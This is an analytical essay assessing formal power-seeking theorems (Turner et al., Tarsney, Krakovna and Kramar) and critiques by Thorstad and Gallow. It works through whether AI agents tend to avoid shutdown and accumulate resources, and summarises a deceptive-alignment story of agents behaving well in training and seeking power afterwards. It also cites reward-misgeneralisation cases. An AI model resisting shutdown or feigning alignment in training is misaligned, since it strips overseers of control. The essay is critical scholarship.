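Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, the power of a state is how well an agent starting there could do on average, over some probability distribution of reward functions:

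POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can get from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects it whatever it does next. The later rewards have weights γ, γ² and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front converts their total into an average reward per step.

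For example, suppose a robot starts in a lobby. The west door leads to a west hall and then to a west room, where the robot stays forever. The east door leads to an east hall, from which the robot can go to either of two east rooms and stay there forever. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the west hall has a POWER of 1/2, which is the average of one such reward. The east hall has a POWER of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such rewards.

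These figures depend on the distribution. If we knew that the west room had a reward of 1 and every other state had a reward of 0, the west hall would have a POWER of 1 and the east hall a POWER of 0. So even the claim that going east gives the robot more POWER can be true for most distributions but not all.

### Matching one set of futures with another

Let γ be 1/2. The reward in the hall then has a weight of 1/2, and the rewards in the room have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which also add up to 1/2. Going west is therefore worth half the sum of the rewards in the west hall and the west room. Going east is worth half the sum of the rewards in the east hall and the better east room. The lobby's reward is the same either way, so we can ignore it.

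Now take any reward function that favours going west. Exchange the rewards of the two halls, and exchange the rewards of the west room and the first east room:

| | West hall | West room | East hall | First east room | Second east room | Worth of going west | Worth of going east |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| After | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

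After the exchange, the robot can get in the east what it could previously get in the west. In the west, it now gets what it could previously get in the first east room, which was worse. So the new reward function favours going east, whatever the original numbers were.

Making the exchange twice restores the original function, so no two functions have the same partner. Within an orbit, each function that favours west therefore has its own partner that favours east, so at least half of the functions with a preference favour east. Sometimes more than half do. For example, if one of the six states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, three of the six possible positions for the reward favour going east, two favour going west, and the robot is indifferent if the reward is in the lobby.

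Turner and colleagues prove that this works at every discount rate if the futures available after one move contain a copy of those available after the other, and if some conditions about returning to the fork hold. Applying the exchange to whole distributions of rewards shows that the east hall also has more POWER under at least half of the distributions in each orbit, again leaving out ties.

The copy has to be exact, which is a hard condition to meet. If the east hall took two steps to cross instead of one, no exchange of states would turn the western future into an eastern one. Turner and colleagues therefore also study agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future. The steps spent in the halls don't affect that average, so the matching only has to cover the final rooms.

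This gives the paper's main result about shutdown. Suppose an agent could end up staying forever in any of several states. For any one of them, at least half of each orbit favours ending up in a different one (leaving out ties). If there are at least three such states, it is false that at least half of each orbit favours ending up in that one. An agent can't leave the state of being shut down, so an agent that tends to end up elsewhere must avoid entering it. It may still enter states it can leave, just as a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still pass through it.

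The paper offers only a conjecture about accumulating resources and cautions that it does not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Turner (2022) went further in his doctoral thesis, taking the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. Counting orbit members is not enough to show that such resistance is very probable.

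### Agents that do not choose optimally

The matching argument requires only that the agent's choice change when we exchange the utilities. It hardly depends on the agent choosing well. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* from A to B if, whenever it favours A, some permutation of its parameters makes it favour B. The parameters might be a utility function or any other input that affects the choice.

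Suppose that in every orbit we can find n such permutations, and that they never produce the same result twice. If m members of an orbit favour A, at least n × m members favour B. So B is favoured by at least this fraction of the members with a preference:

n/(n + 1)

In the three-prize problem, two swaps turn a preference for taking *a* into one for waiting, so n is 2 and at least two thirds of each orbit must favour waiting. The following rules give different counts for the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0:

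| Decision rule | Assignments that make waiting more likely |
|---|---|
| Choose the best prize | 4 of 6 |
| Choose the worst prize | 4 of 6 |
| Choose a prize at random | 6 of 6 |
| Always take *a* | 0 of 6 |

An agent that always chooses the worst prize is as irrational as it could be, but it waits just as often as a rational one. The theorem therefore applies to more than rational agents, and the tendency to wait need not have anything to do with pursuing goals intelligently.

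Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has five possible first actions, including going down a ladder. If the rewards attach to the actions themselves, at least four fifths of each orbit, leaving out ties, favour doing something other than going down. The same holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries the actions and then picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

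But suppose going down were the only way to survive, and survival led to many final outcomes. If rewards depended on the final outcome rather than on actions, most reward functions would favour going down. The same theorem predicts opposite first moves, depending on whether the agent cares about its actions or their results. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

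Retargetability also depends on what an algorithm can learn. Far more screens are available outside the first room than inside it, so if the reward depends on the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps, a perfect planner would leave the room under the great majority of reward functions. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for video games, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the reward could not retarget it towards the others. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power.

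### Chance, cycles and reversible acts

Readers on internet forums argued that Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to far fewer environments than the paper's abstract suggests. Some of these objections are stronger than others when we check them against the final paper.

The theorems can apply to environments that involve chance, contrary to one objection, but only if the probabilities match exactly. Suppose our robot cares only about its final room. An unreliable door in the east hall sends it to the east room it wants nine times in ten, and to the other east room otherwise, while going west always leads to the west room. Swapping rooms can't turn a certainty into a 90% chance, so the theorem doesn't apply.

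The conclusion can also fail. Suppose the three rooms have rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0 in some order. When the west room has the 0.95 reward, going east is worth only 0.9, so the robot goes west in four of the six assignments. But this only happens in orbits where the middle reward is close to the top one. If the three rewards are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, the robot still goes east 63% of the time, compared with 67% when the door is reliable. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance can make their condition hard to satisfy, and hope that future work will cover environments that are "almost similar".

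Contrary to another objection, the theorems do allow for cycles, in which an agent visits the same states again and again. The main example in the final paper includes pairs of states between which the agent can go back and forth. But the exchange has to match each cycle with another of the same length. Suppose that going west forces the robot to alternate between two rooms forever, while going east lets it choose one of two rooms and stay there. No eastern future is a copy of the western one, so the theorem doesn't apply.

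Going east is still optimal for at least half of each orbit here. There are six ways to choose which two of the four rewards go to the western rooms. Going west is worth the average of those two rewards, so it can beat the better eastern room only if the highest reward is in the west, which is true in three of the six cases. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for the tendency but not necessary.

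The theorems also don't exclude all reversible acts. For the claim about POWER, the conditions rule out returning to the fork after the less powerful move, but not after the more powerful one. If the robot could walk back from the east hall to the lobby, the matching argument would still work. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01, so a patient agent has little reason to prefer one state to the other.

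### When more power is a detour

Turner presented an early version of the work as showing that optimal agents generally seek out states with more power, but withdrew this interpretation after colleagues found a problem with it. The theorem related how much a set of paths contributed to POWER to how often those paths were optimal. But calculating the contribution already required knowing how often the paths were optimal, so the theorem couldn't be used to predict how often they would be.

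The general claim is also false. Suppose a hiker can walk straight to a village with two inns, or climb to a pass with a mountain hut. A longer path leads from the pass to the village. The hiker cares only about the quality of the bed, and takes the shorter route if both lead to the same bed. The pass gives access to three beds and the village to two:

| | Average quality of the best bed available | Chance that this is the best first move |
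|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Village | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The three qualities are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1. The pass has more POWER, but it is a detour for anyone who would end up in the village. An appendix to the final paper gives the same four figures for one of its examples.

A critic on one of the forums made a similar point with a driver on a one-way street who can park in any of five spaces but can't go back. As in "Take or Wait?" with five prizes, driving on is better four fifths of the time, even though it gives up an option. The driver also usually won't end up in the last space. The theorems about average reward concern where an agent ends up, which doesn't settle whether each step on the way gains or loses power.

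Turner and colleagues draw conclusions about an agent's first move by looking for choices where each option leads to a separate set of final states and one set contains a copy of the other. In these cases, the option that gives the agent more power also tends to be optimal. They think such choices are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions.

### Goals that depend on only a few features

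In a world with trillions of states, most members of an orbit reward states in no discernible pattern, and probably nobody would choose one on purpose. Goals are usually simpler. An agent might care only about how much grain and timber it has, and assign a fixed weight to each unit of either.

Suppose this agent can burn down its warehouse, or open it and take one unit of either good. If the three outcomes can have any utilities, four of the six ways to assign them three different values favour opening the warehouse. But if utility is a weighted sum of the amounts, having nothing must be worth 0. When the weights are −1 and −2, opening the warehouse is worth −1 at best, so the agent burns it down. Swapping the weights doesn't change this, so both utility functions in this smaller orbit favour burning the warehouse down.

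Turner and Tadepalli's theorem excludes this case because it requires the permuted parameters to be ones the agent could have. Giving "nothing" the utility of grain would produce a function that is not a weighted sum. In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward for each item of treasure it collects, and they assume that all the rewards are positive.

Restricting the utility functions doesn't always weaken the tendency. If each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the agent burns the warehouse only when both are negative. It therefore opens the warehouse three quarters of the time, more than the two thirds we get by treating the three outcomes alike. But the three-quarters figure depends on an assumption about the signs of the weights, which permuting the weights can't justify.

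### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney avoids many of these difficulties by using finite decision trees, which have at least three outcomes and may involve chance. The agent can have any utility function over the final outcomes, and this function needn't be a sum of rewards over time.

Suppose one move leads to position T and another to position U. For each position, we can list all the lotteries the agent could bring about by following some plan from there. The agent may also randomise between plans, so the list includes every mixture. Tarsney defines four ways in which T can give an agent more power than U:

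| T has more power by | Condition | A random agent chooses T |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | T offers every lottery that U offers, and more | more often than U |
| Interiority | Every lottery in U lies strictly inside the set that T offers | with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | T offers a relabelled copy of U's lotteries, and more | at least as often as U |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of U's lotteries lies strictly inside the set that T offers | more often than U |

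A "random agent" maximises expected utility, breaks ties at random and has a utility function that is randomly generated in Tarsney's sense. Each entry in the last column must hold under every distribution this definition allows. Tarsney calls a relation *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and *absolutely* convergent if it is certain to.

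His Proposition 1 covers inclusion, where every lottery available from U is also available from T, so T is never worse. T is sometimes better because it also offers a lottery that U does not. That lottery can't be a mixture of U's lotteries, or U would offer it too, so some utility function ranks it above everything in U. By the margin rule, all sufficiently similar functions do the same, and a random agent has a positive chance of having one of them. When T is not better, the agent is indifferent and tosses a coin, so overall it chooses T more than half the time, though possibly only slightly more.

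Proposition 2 states that interiority is absolutely convergent. U is strictly inside T if, from any lottery in U, the agent could move a little probability from any possible outcome to any other and still have a lottery that T offers. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, it can take its favourite lottery in U and move some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so T is strictly better. For example, suppose U gives three outcomes an equal chance, while T also lets the agent move a tenth of the total probability from any outcome to any other. An agent with utilities 1, 0.6 and 0 expects a utility of about 0.53 from U and 0.63 from T.

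The agent should also try to reach T even at some risk of the worst outcome, as long as that risk is below about 16%. Tarsney points out that under interiority every agent with a goal will accept some such risk, though it may be tiny. Under inclusion, only some agents will.

The other two relations depend only on how much control the agent has, not on which outcomes it can control. Permuting the outcomes doesn't change the probability of a randomly generated utility function, so a random agent is as likely to prefer U to a relabelled copy of U as the reverse. Permuted inclusion is therefore weakly convergent (Proposition 3), but it isn't strictly convergent. Suppose U gives three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while T offers (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and their mixtures. Swapping the first two outcomes turns U's lottery into one that T offers. But an agent chooses U if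 it prefers the first outcome to the second, and T if it prefers the second, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

Proposition 4 states that permuted interiority is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Tarsney's example to show that it isn't absolutely convergent doesn't work, because the more powerful position offers only two certain outcomes and their mixtures. These form a line segment, which has no interior in the set of all lotteries over four outcomes. The claim is still true, as a different example shows. Suppose T offers (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and their mixtures, while U offers only (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the first two outcomes, U's lottery becomes (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which is at the centre of the triangle that T offers. But an agent that values only the second outcome chooses U, because it gets that outcome with probability 2/3 from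 U and at most 0.3 from T. If utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, a random agent chooses T about 56% of the time.

### Do real choices have this structure?

Tarsney argues that these relations cover many of the things agents supposedly have reason to pursue. A dead agent can't affect anything, so death leaves it with a single lottery. If a living agent could bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This result is closely related to Good's theorem. All-purpose resources such as money may increase power by interiority, but Tarsney considers this connection more tenuous.

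The argument about survival depends on how we describe the outcomes. In Gallow's game of Russian roulette, dying in the first round is a separate outcome, which an agent can't bring about by staying alive and doing nothing. So an agent that survives can't reach every outcome it could have reached by dying.

This problem arises in every grand-world decision, because different acts share no possible outcomes. T therefore can't contain any of U's lotteries, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold. Permuted interiority can't hold either, because every lottery in T gives U's outcomes zero probability, which leaves T without an interior.

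Permuted inclusion can still hold, and in a grand-world decision it is strictly convergent. Suppose T offers a relabelled copy of U's lotteries and at least one other lottery. Some utility function ranks that other lottery above every lottery in the copy. Since U's outcomes are separate from T's, we can give all of U's outcomes a utility in between. The agent then prefers U to the copy but prefers T to U. A random agent is as likely to prefer U to the copy as the copy to U, so these functions make it more likely to choose T than U. In the three-prize problem, for example, waiting offers a copy of *a* and one more prize, and a random agent waits two thirds of the time.

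Tarsney leaves open what happens if agents have preferences about their own acts, such as an aversion to seeking power. He thinks no relation would then be absolutely convergent, but weak and strict convergence might still hold if we are equally ignorant about these preferences. The argument about permuted inclusion supports him to that extent, but it relies on permutation symmetry, which is harder to accept when the outcomes include so much detail.

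### Why no ranking of options is complete

Most pairs of positions satisfy none of the four conditions, since real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no definition of power can both rank every pair and predict the choice under all the distributions he allows.

To prove it with four outcomes, we can return to the choice between the power to remove and the power to boost. Removing an outcome gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. Boosting an outcome gives it a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. Here are two possible sets of utilities:

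| Utilities of the four outcomes | Worth of removing | Worth of boosting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent almost certainly chooses to remove if the distribution almost always gives one random outcome a utility of 0 and the others 1. It almost certainly chooses to boost if the distribution almost always gives one random outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Both distributions meet Tarsney's conditions if, as before, we add a small chance of drawing the utilities independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

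A complete ranking has to put removing above boosting, put boosting above removing, or rank them equally. The second distribution rules out putting removing on top, and the first rules out putting boosting on top. Ranking them equally would require each to be at least as likely as the other, so the odds would have to be even, and neither distribution gives even odds.

Tarsney considers one natural measure of power, which is the highest probability with which the agent can bring about some member of a set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. In the example with four outcomes, removing and boosting both score 31/48. This tie matches the odds if the four utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, because the agent should remove if the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest do, and this happens exactly half the time. But under other distributions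 the odds could be almost anything, which the measure does not show.

### Nearly absolute power

Tarsney thinks this incompleteness matters less for an agent that has a chance of *absolute power*, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get its favourite outcome, whatever that is, so no other position is better under any utility function. The agent also has more power by inclusion than it would have in any position without absolute power.

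Absolute power is probably impossible, but expected utility changes only gradually as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has a utility of 0. If it tries to gain power and succeeds, it can bring about any outcome with a probability of 0.99, so success is worth at least 0.99. If it fails, it gets the worst outcome. An agent that expects 0.5 without seeking power should try if its chance of success is above about 51%. If it expects 0.95, the chance must be above about 96%.

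So even here the prediction depends on how satisfied the agent would be otherwise. Tarsney accepts that nearly absolute power may not tempt an agent that already has very good prospects or would lose a lot by trying to get it. He also expects instrumental convergence to be less informative if future AI agents live in a world like ours, where seeking power is very risky and even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power.

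An agent with absolute power in this sense need not have taken power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power must at least partly reduce another's, but neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues offer a theorem about when this happens.

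### Is power useful by definition?

Gallow doubts that theorems like these establish anything interesting. He argues that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, then power is useful by definition. That claim is easy to prove because it has so little content.

Tarsney replies that his relations, unlike the power in Gallow's example, don't refer to the agent's own ends. He grants that his first two propositions are elementary, but says they matter because they imply that agents may give something up or take a risk to gain power, and because they also apply to more specific goals such as survival and information. Turner and colleagues likewise deny that optimal agents seek POWER by definition. They are right, because an optimal agent can avoid a detour to a more powerful state.

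Gallow's objection is strongest against inclusion, since an agent that chooses well obviously can't do worse with a larger set of lotteries. The more specific claims are not trivial, but they depend on whether survival, information and money enlarge the set in the required way. Money would increase an agent's power by interiority only if it helped with every goal the agent might have, including the goal of owning nothing.

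## What may be inferred about the goals and conduct of actual agents?

A theorem applies to whatever satisfies its assumptions. Before we use a theorem about power to predict what an actual agent will do, we have to establish four things:

- The agent maximises expected utility, or follows some other decision rule that the theorem covers.
- The theorem describes the outcomes in the way that matters to the agent.
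- The agent's options meet the theorem's conditions.
- The agent's goals arise in a way that fits the theorem's measure of "most".

A theorem about most agents needs all four premises, while a universal theorem replaces the last with the simpler premise that the agent's utility function belongs to the class.

### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

One argument that training must produce an agent that maximises expected utility is that other agents incur avoidable losses. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, and will pay a cent to swap any prize for one it prefers. If it starts with *a*, it pays to swap *a* for *c*, then *c* for *b*, then *b* for *a*. It ends with the prize it started with and three cents less. A training process that rewards good performance would penalise such losses, so on this view it would eventually produce an agent that maximises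 expected utility.

Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his theorems but is sceptical of this argument for it. He refers readers to critical appraisals by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Thorstad also cites Bales, for the point that artificial agents may not obviously be well modelled as having and optimising goals.

The argument has at least two gaps. First, it counts against circular preferences, but an agent can fail to maximise expected utility without having any. A resolute agent with Allais's preferences, for example, sticks to its original plan, so nobody can lead it step by step into a sure loss. Second, training can only penalise losses that happen during training. If nobody offers the agent the series of swaps that would exploit its circular preferences, they cause no loss for training to penalise.

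Some results about power hold without this premise. If one position offers every lottery that a second offers, a resolute agent that ranks complete plans by any numerical measure will find the first at least as good as the second. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers even agents that choose badly, as long as changing their parameters would redirect their choices. They speculate that real training works this way, because different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this conjecture goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own argument.

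We can also test whether a system behaves as though it had the goal it was given. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the key still influenced the agent's behaviour. Predicting the agent's path from the goal alone would have worked well with the door and less well without it. We could say that the agent also values keys a little, but as Shah's construction showed, we can always find a utility function that fits behaviour we have already seen.

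### Do the outcomes and options match?

In many of the models that Turner and colleagues study, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad asks what would happen if we replaced this state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available elsewhere. The theorem that predicted agents would tend to avoid shutdown then predicts that they will tend to enter Dreamland.

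The three-prize problem gives rough numbers. Let *a* be shutdown and *b* and *c* be two things the agent could do if it stayed on. If the outcomes are interchangeable and there are no ties, an agent with random goals chooses shutdown one time in three. If we replace *a* with eight different dreams, the agent chooses to dream eight times in ten.

Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defender with a dilemma. If the prediction is right, we can make agents safe by building them a Dreamland. If it's wrong because a sophisticated agent would value all the dreams about equally, counting states doesn't reliably predict how agents will treat shutdown.

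A defender could accept that the dreams are alike and still say that agents will avoid shutdown. The dreams are alike because they all leave the outside world the same, which is not true of everything an agent could do while running. An agent that cares about the outside world would therefore treat Dreamland as one outcome and the alternatives as many. I find this reasonable for agents built to get things done in the world, but it assumes something about what those agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

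The agent's options also rarely meet the theorems' conditions exactly, because most real choices involve trade-offs. Tarsney points out that Good's theorem is informative even though information is almost never free, and he thinks his own results may be useful approximations in the same way.

Whether the approximation is good depends on the size of the costs. Suppose the utilities of the three prizes are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, and an agent that waits has a probability *q* of ending up with nothing, which is worth 0. It then waits with probability

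(2/3) × (1 − q)

A risk of 1% makes almost no difference. At a risk of 25%, the agent takes *a* half the time, and at 50%, it takes *a* two times in three. Having more prizes to choose from is just as useful as before, but fewer agents will accept the risk that comes with it.

### Where do the goals come from?

An agent with random goals waits two times in three in the original problem. Now suppose that a factory makes such agents, and half of them come out with *a* as their favourite prize. The other half have random goals. All of the agents in one half take *a*, and so do a third of those in the other half:

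1/2 + (1/2) × (1/3) = 2/3

So two thirds of the agents take *a*. The prediction has reversed only because the factory now produces the goals in different proportions. The decision problem is the same, and four of the six assignments in each orbit still favour waiting.

A smaller share would also have been enough. If a fraction *f* of the agents have *a* as their favourite and the rest have random goals, the probability of waiting is (1 − f) × 2/3, which is below one half when *f* is more than a quarter. Information about the factory can also strengthen the original prediction. If half of the agents had *b* as their favourite instead, five sixths of all the agents would wait.

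Thorstad makes a similar objection to orbits. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. He would rob her if the values were swapped, but that is no reason to expect him to, because he could not easily have had the swapped values. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, with values of −150 and −500, only a quarter of the permutations favour helping. With a hundred possible acts, only 1% would. But he is no less likely to help her, because the number of terrible things he could do had no influence on how he acquired his values.

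He considers two ways of reading the theorem as a claim about behaviour. It might describe how an agent reasons, but agents act on their own values, not on permutations of them. If an agent is uncertain about its rewards, its expected utilities already take that into account. Or the theorem might mean that the agent could easily have turned out differently if its designers or environment had been slightly different. This is a claim about how agents acquire goals, which Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include.

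One could reply that training does go wrong, and Thorstad himself gives several examples. An agent rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys and collected them while ignoring the chests. If designers can't reliably give simple agents the right goals, perhaps we should expect them to do even worse with complicated ones.

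Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, which was no longer the best model available, whether it would give every living human a tumour to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that such systems understand what people want, but weak evidence about what they would do. Thorstad's own 2024 paper distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and an agent could understand morality well but have little motivation to act on it.

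The examples show that training sometimes produces the wrong goal, but not that every wrong goal is equally likely. The agent that collected keys had learned a goal closely connected with its training, and it would be very surprising if it had started to value an arbitrary arrangement of the furniture instead.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues for a particular mechanism instead of counting goals. Suppose an agent has a goal its makers would not want, and it understands that they penalise bad behaviour. It behaves well during training to avoid the penalties. This earns it high rewards, which reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. When it later detects that training is over, it seeks power more openly.

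If this is right, we don't need to know what most possible goals favour, because training would favour goals that lead to power-seeking. But an agent with the intended goal would also behave well and earn high rewards. The mechanism explains why training might fail to remove a bad goal, but we would still need to know how often such goals arise.

### Goals that are compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to replace random goals with goals that fit an agent's training. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as the set of reward functions under which the agent's action is the best in every state it visited during training. They assume that the agent learns one of these reward functions, each with equal probability.

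Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. The training-compatible set therefore includes reward functions for reaching the coin and others for reaching the end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent that arrives in a new state, where it can either shut down or do something else. The agent cannot reach any state from its training from there. We can therefore permute the rewards of the unseen states in any way, and they will still be compatible with training.

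Suppose the agent could also go to any of three rooms and stay there forever. It collects the reward for being shut down only once, but it can collect a room's reward repeatedly. So if shutting down is best, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of the rooms. Swapping the shutdown reward with any room's reward then makes it better for the agent to stay on. The three swaps give three different reward functions, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, avoiding shutdown is better for at least three quarters of the reward functions in each orbit, leaving out ties. With *n* rooms, the fraction is at least n/(n + 1).

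For a room to count, the agent must also be patient enough that its visits there, discounted for delay, add up to more than one. If the agent takes ten steps to reach a room where it can then stay, the discount factor must be above about 0.82. As the agent becomes more patient, more distant rooms count and the guaranteed majority grows.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and say they would like future work to relax them. The assumption that rewards are never negative matters a great deal. Suppose the shutdown state and three rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Each room is one step away and the discount factor is 0.9, so staying in a room is worth ten times its reward. The best room has a reward of at least 3, so going there is worth at least 30, ignoring the discount for the first step, which is the same for both options. Shutting down gives its reward only once,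 so it is worth at most 4. Staying on is therefore better under all 24 ways of assigning the rewards.

If we subtract 5 from every reward, the rewards become −4, −3, −2 and −1. Even a room with a reward of −1 is then worth −10 in the long run, while shutting down is worth at least −4, so all 24 assignments favour shutting down. Adding a constant to every reward changes which option is better here because the agent can end the process early. To use the theorem, we need some reason to think that the agent finds continued existence at worst neutral.

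The assumption that no training state is reachable from the new one is just as important. It lets us permute the rewards freely, but it also means that training doesn't constrain the rewards that matter in the new situation, so the agent's goals there are as random as in the earlier theorems.

The CoinRun agent suggests that real training has more influence than this. It went to the end of the level, as it had during training. If its rewards in unfamiliar states had been unrelated to its rewards in familiar ones, we would have had no reason to expect it to go there.

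Krakovna and Kramar could reply that they aim only to predict that the agent will avoid shutdown, whatever else it wants. An agent that wants to reach the end of the level also has to stay on until it gets there. But we can infer that from this agent's goal, so we don't need a theorem about most of the goals in the set.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as analytic rather than experimental, and says it moves the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training. It adds that Turner's argument that reward is not what trained policies optimise is a caution here too. Krakovna and Kramar don't assume that the agent optimises the reward its trainers gave it, but they do assume that it learns some reward function that explains its training behaviour and goes on optimising that function in new situations.

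### Useful, pursued and pursued at any cost

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from what would help agents to what they are likely to pursue. Thorstad separates these claims and adds a third:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
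- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most people don't find the prospect of taking over the world attractive, so expecting to fail isn't the only reason very few try.

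Arguments that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe need the third claim. Thorstad objects that the theorems usually support a different claim, a problem he calls *premise shifting*. Turner and colleagues' main results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. If an agent were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why we couldn't stop it, but not why it was trying in the first place.

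Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents, in keeping their options open, will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that keeping options open might not require this, and cites Gallow's point that a world without humans could offer an agent fewer options, because there would be fewer other agents to interact with. In Turner's defence, I think an agent that stops us from switching it off has already taken some power from us, whatever its goals are, but that is much less than disempowering us permanently.

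Thorstad describes an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) that deals with resources directly. In it, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe and maximises the sum of its utilities for all the regions. Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of one region is worth at most *c* to the agent. If the agent can feasibly take resources from that region and gain more than *c* elsewhere, every optimal strategy does take resources from it.

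Their illustration is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit in one region to get the energy to switch on a bit in another, and it gives each region a weight. If the humans' region has a weight of 2 and another region has a weight of 3, each transfer out of the humans' region gains the agent 1 per time step. But if the designers raise the weight of the humans' region to 4, the agent gains by moving resources there instead. Thorstad points out that the theorem gives no reason to expect the designers to choose a low weight.

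Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even an agent that gives our region a high weight will rearrange it to suit its own preferences, and that the result is unlikely to satisfy human preferences because they are so complicated. This is a good reply to the suggestion that a high weight would be enough. But as Thorstad says, the theorems don't show that an agent's preferences will differ from ours in this way.

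Thorstad also raises what he calls the *wise fool problem*, that the models treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. This objection has some force against models in which agents merely collect rewards from states, but less against Tarsney's theorems, which don't specify how an agent thinks and allow it any utility function over the outcomes. An agent might also understand the reasons against disempowering humanity and not be moved by them. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but thinks it needs an argument, since even agents with imperfect moral motivation usually don't want to take over the world.

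Tarsney suggests a more modest use for the theorems. Suppose that most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goals, and that it's hard to be sure we have given an agent the goals we intended. Then we shouldn't be *extremely* confident that a new agent has no tendency to seek power before we deploy it. This argument requires only that efforts to shape an agent's goals might fail, not that its actual goals be random.

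He adds that the exact probabilities may not matter much for this purpose, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". This seems right, and a much lower chance might be enough too. If there were a 10% chance that the designers would fail to shape the agent's goals, and agents with unshaped goals sought power half the time, the overall chance would be 5%.

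But the 10% doesn't follow from the theorems, and the one half follows only under a particular measure and for a particular kind of power. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to align artificial agents. He also thinks it would be more interesting to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it.

### Testing claims about most goals

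To test whether most goals favour some means, an experimenter has to vary the goal and keep the environment the same. In the grid experiment, the agent's task was always to reach the goal, and the researchers changed whether there was a door. The experiment shows that one system will take a means its goal requires, but it doesn't test what most goals would lead the system to do.

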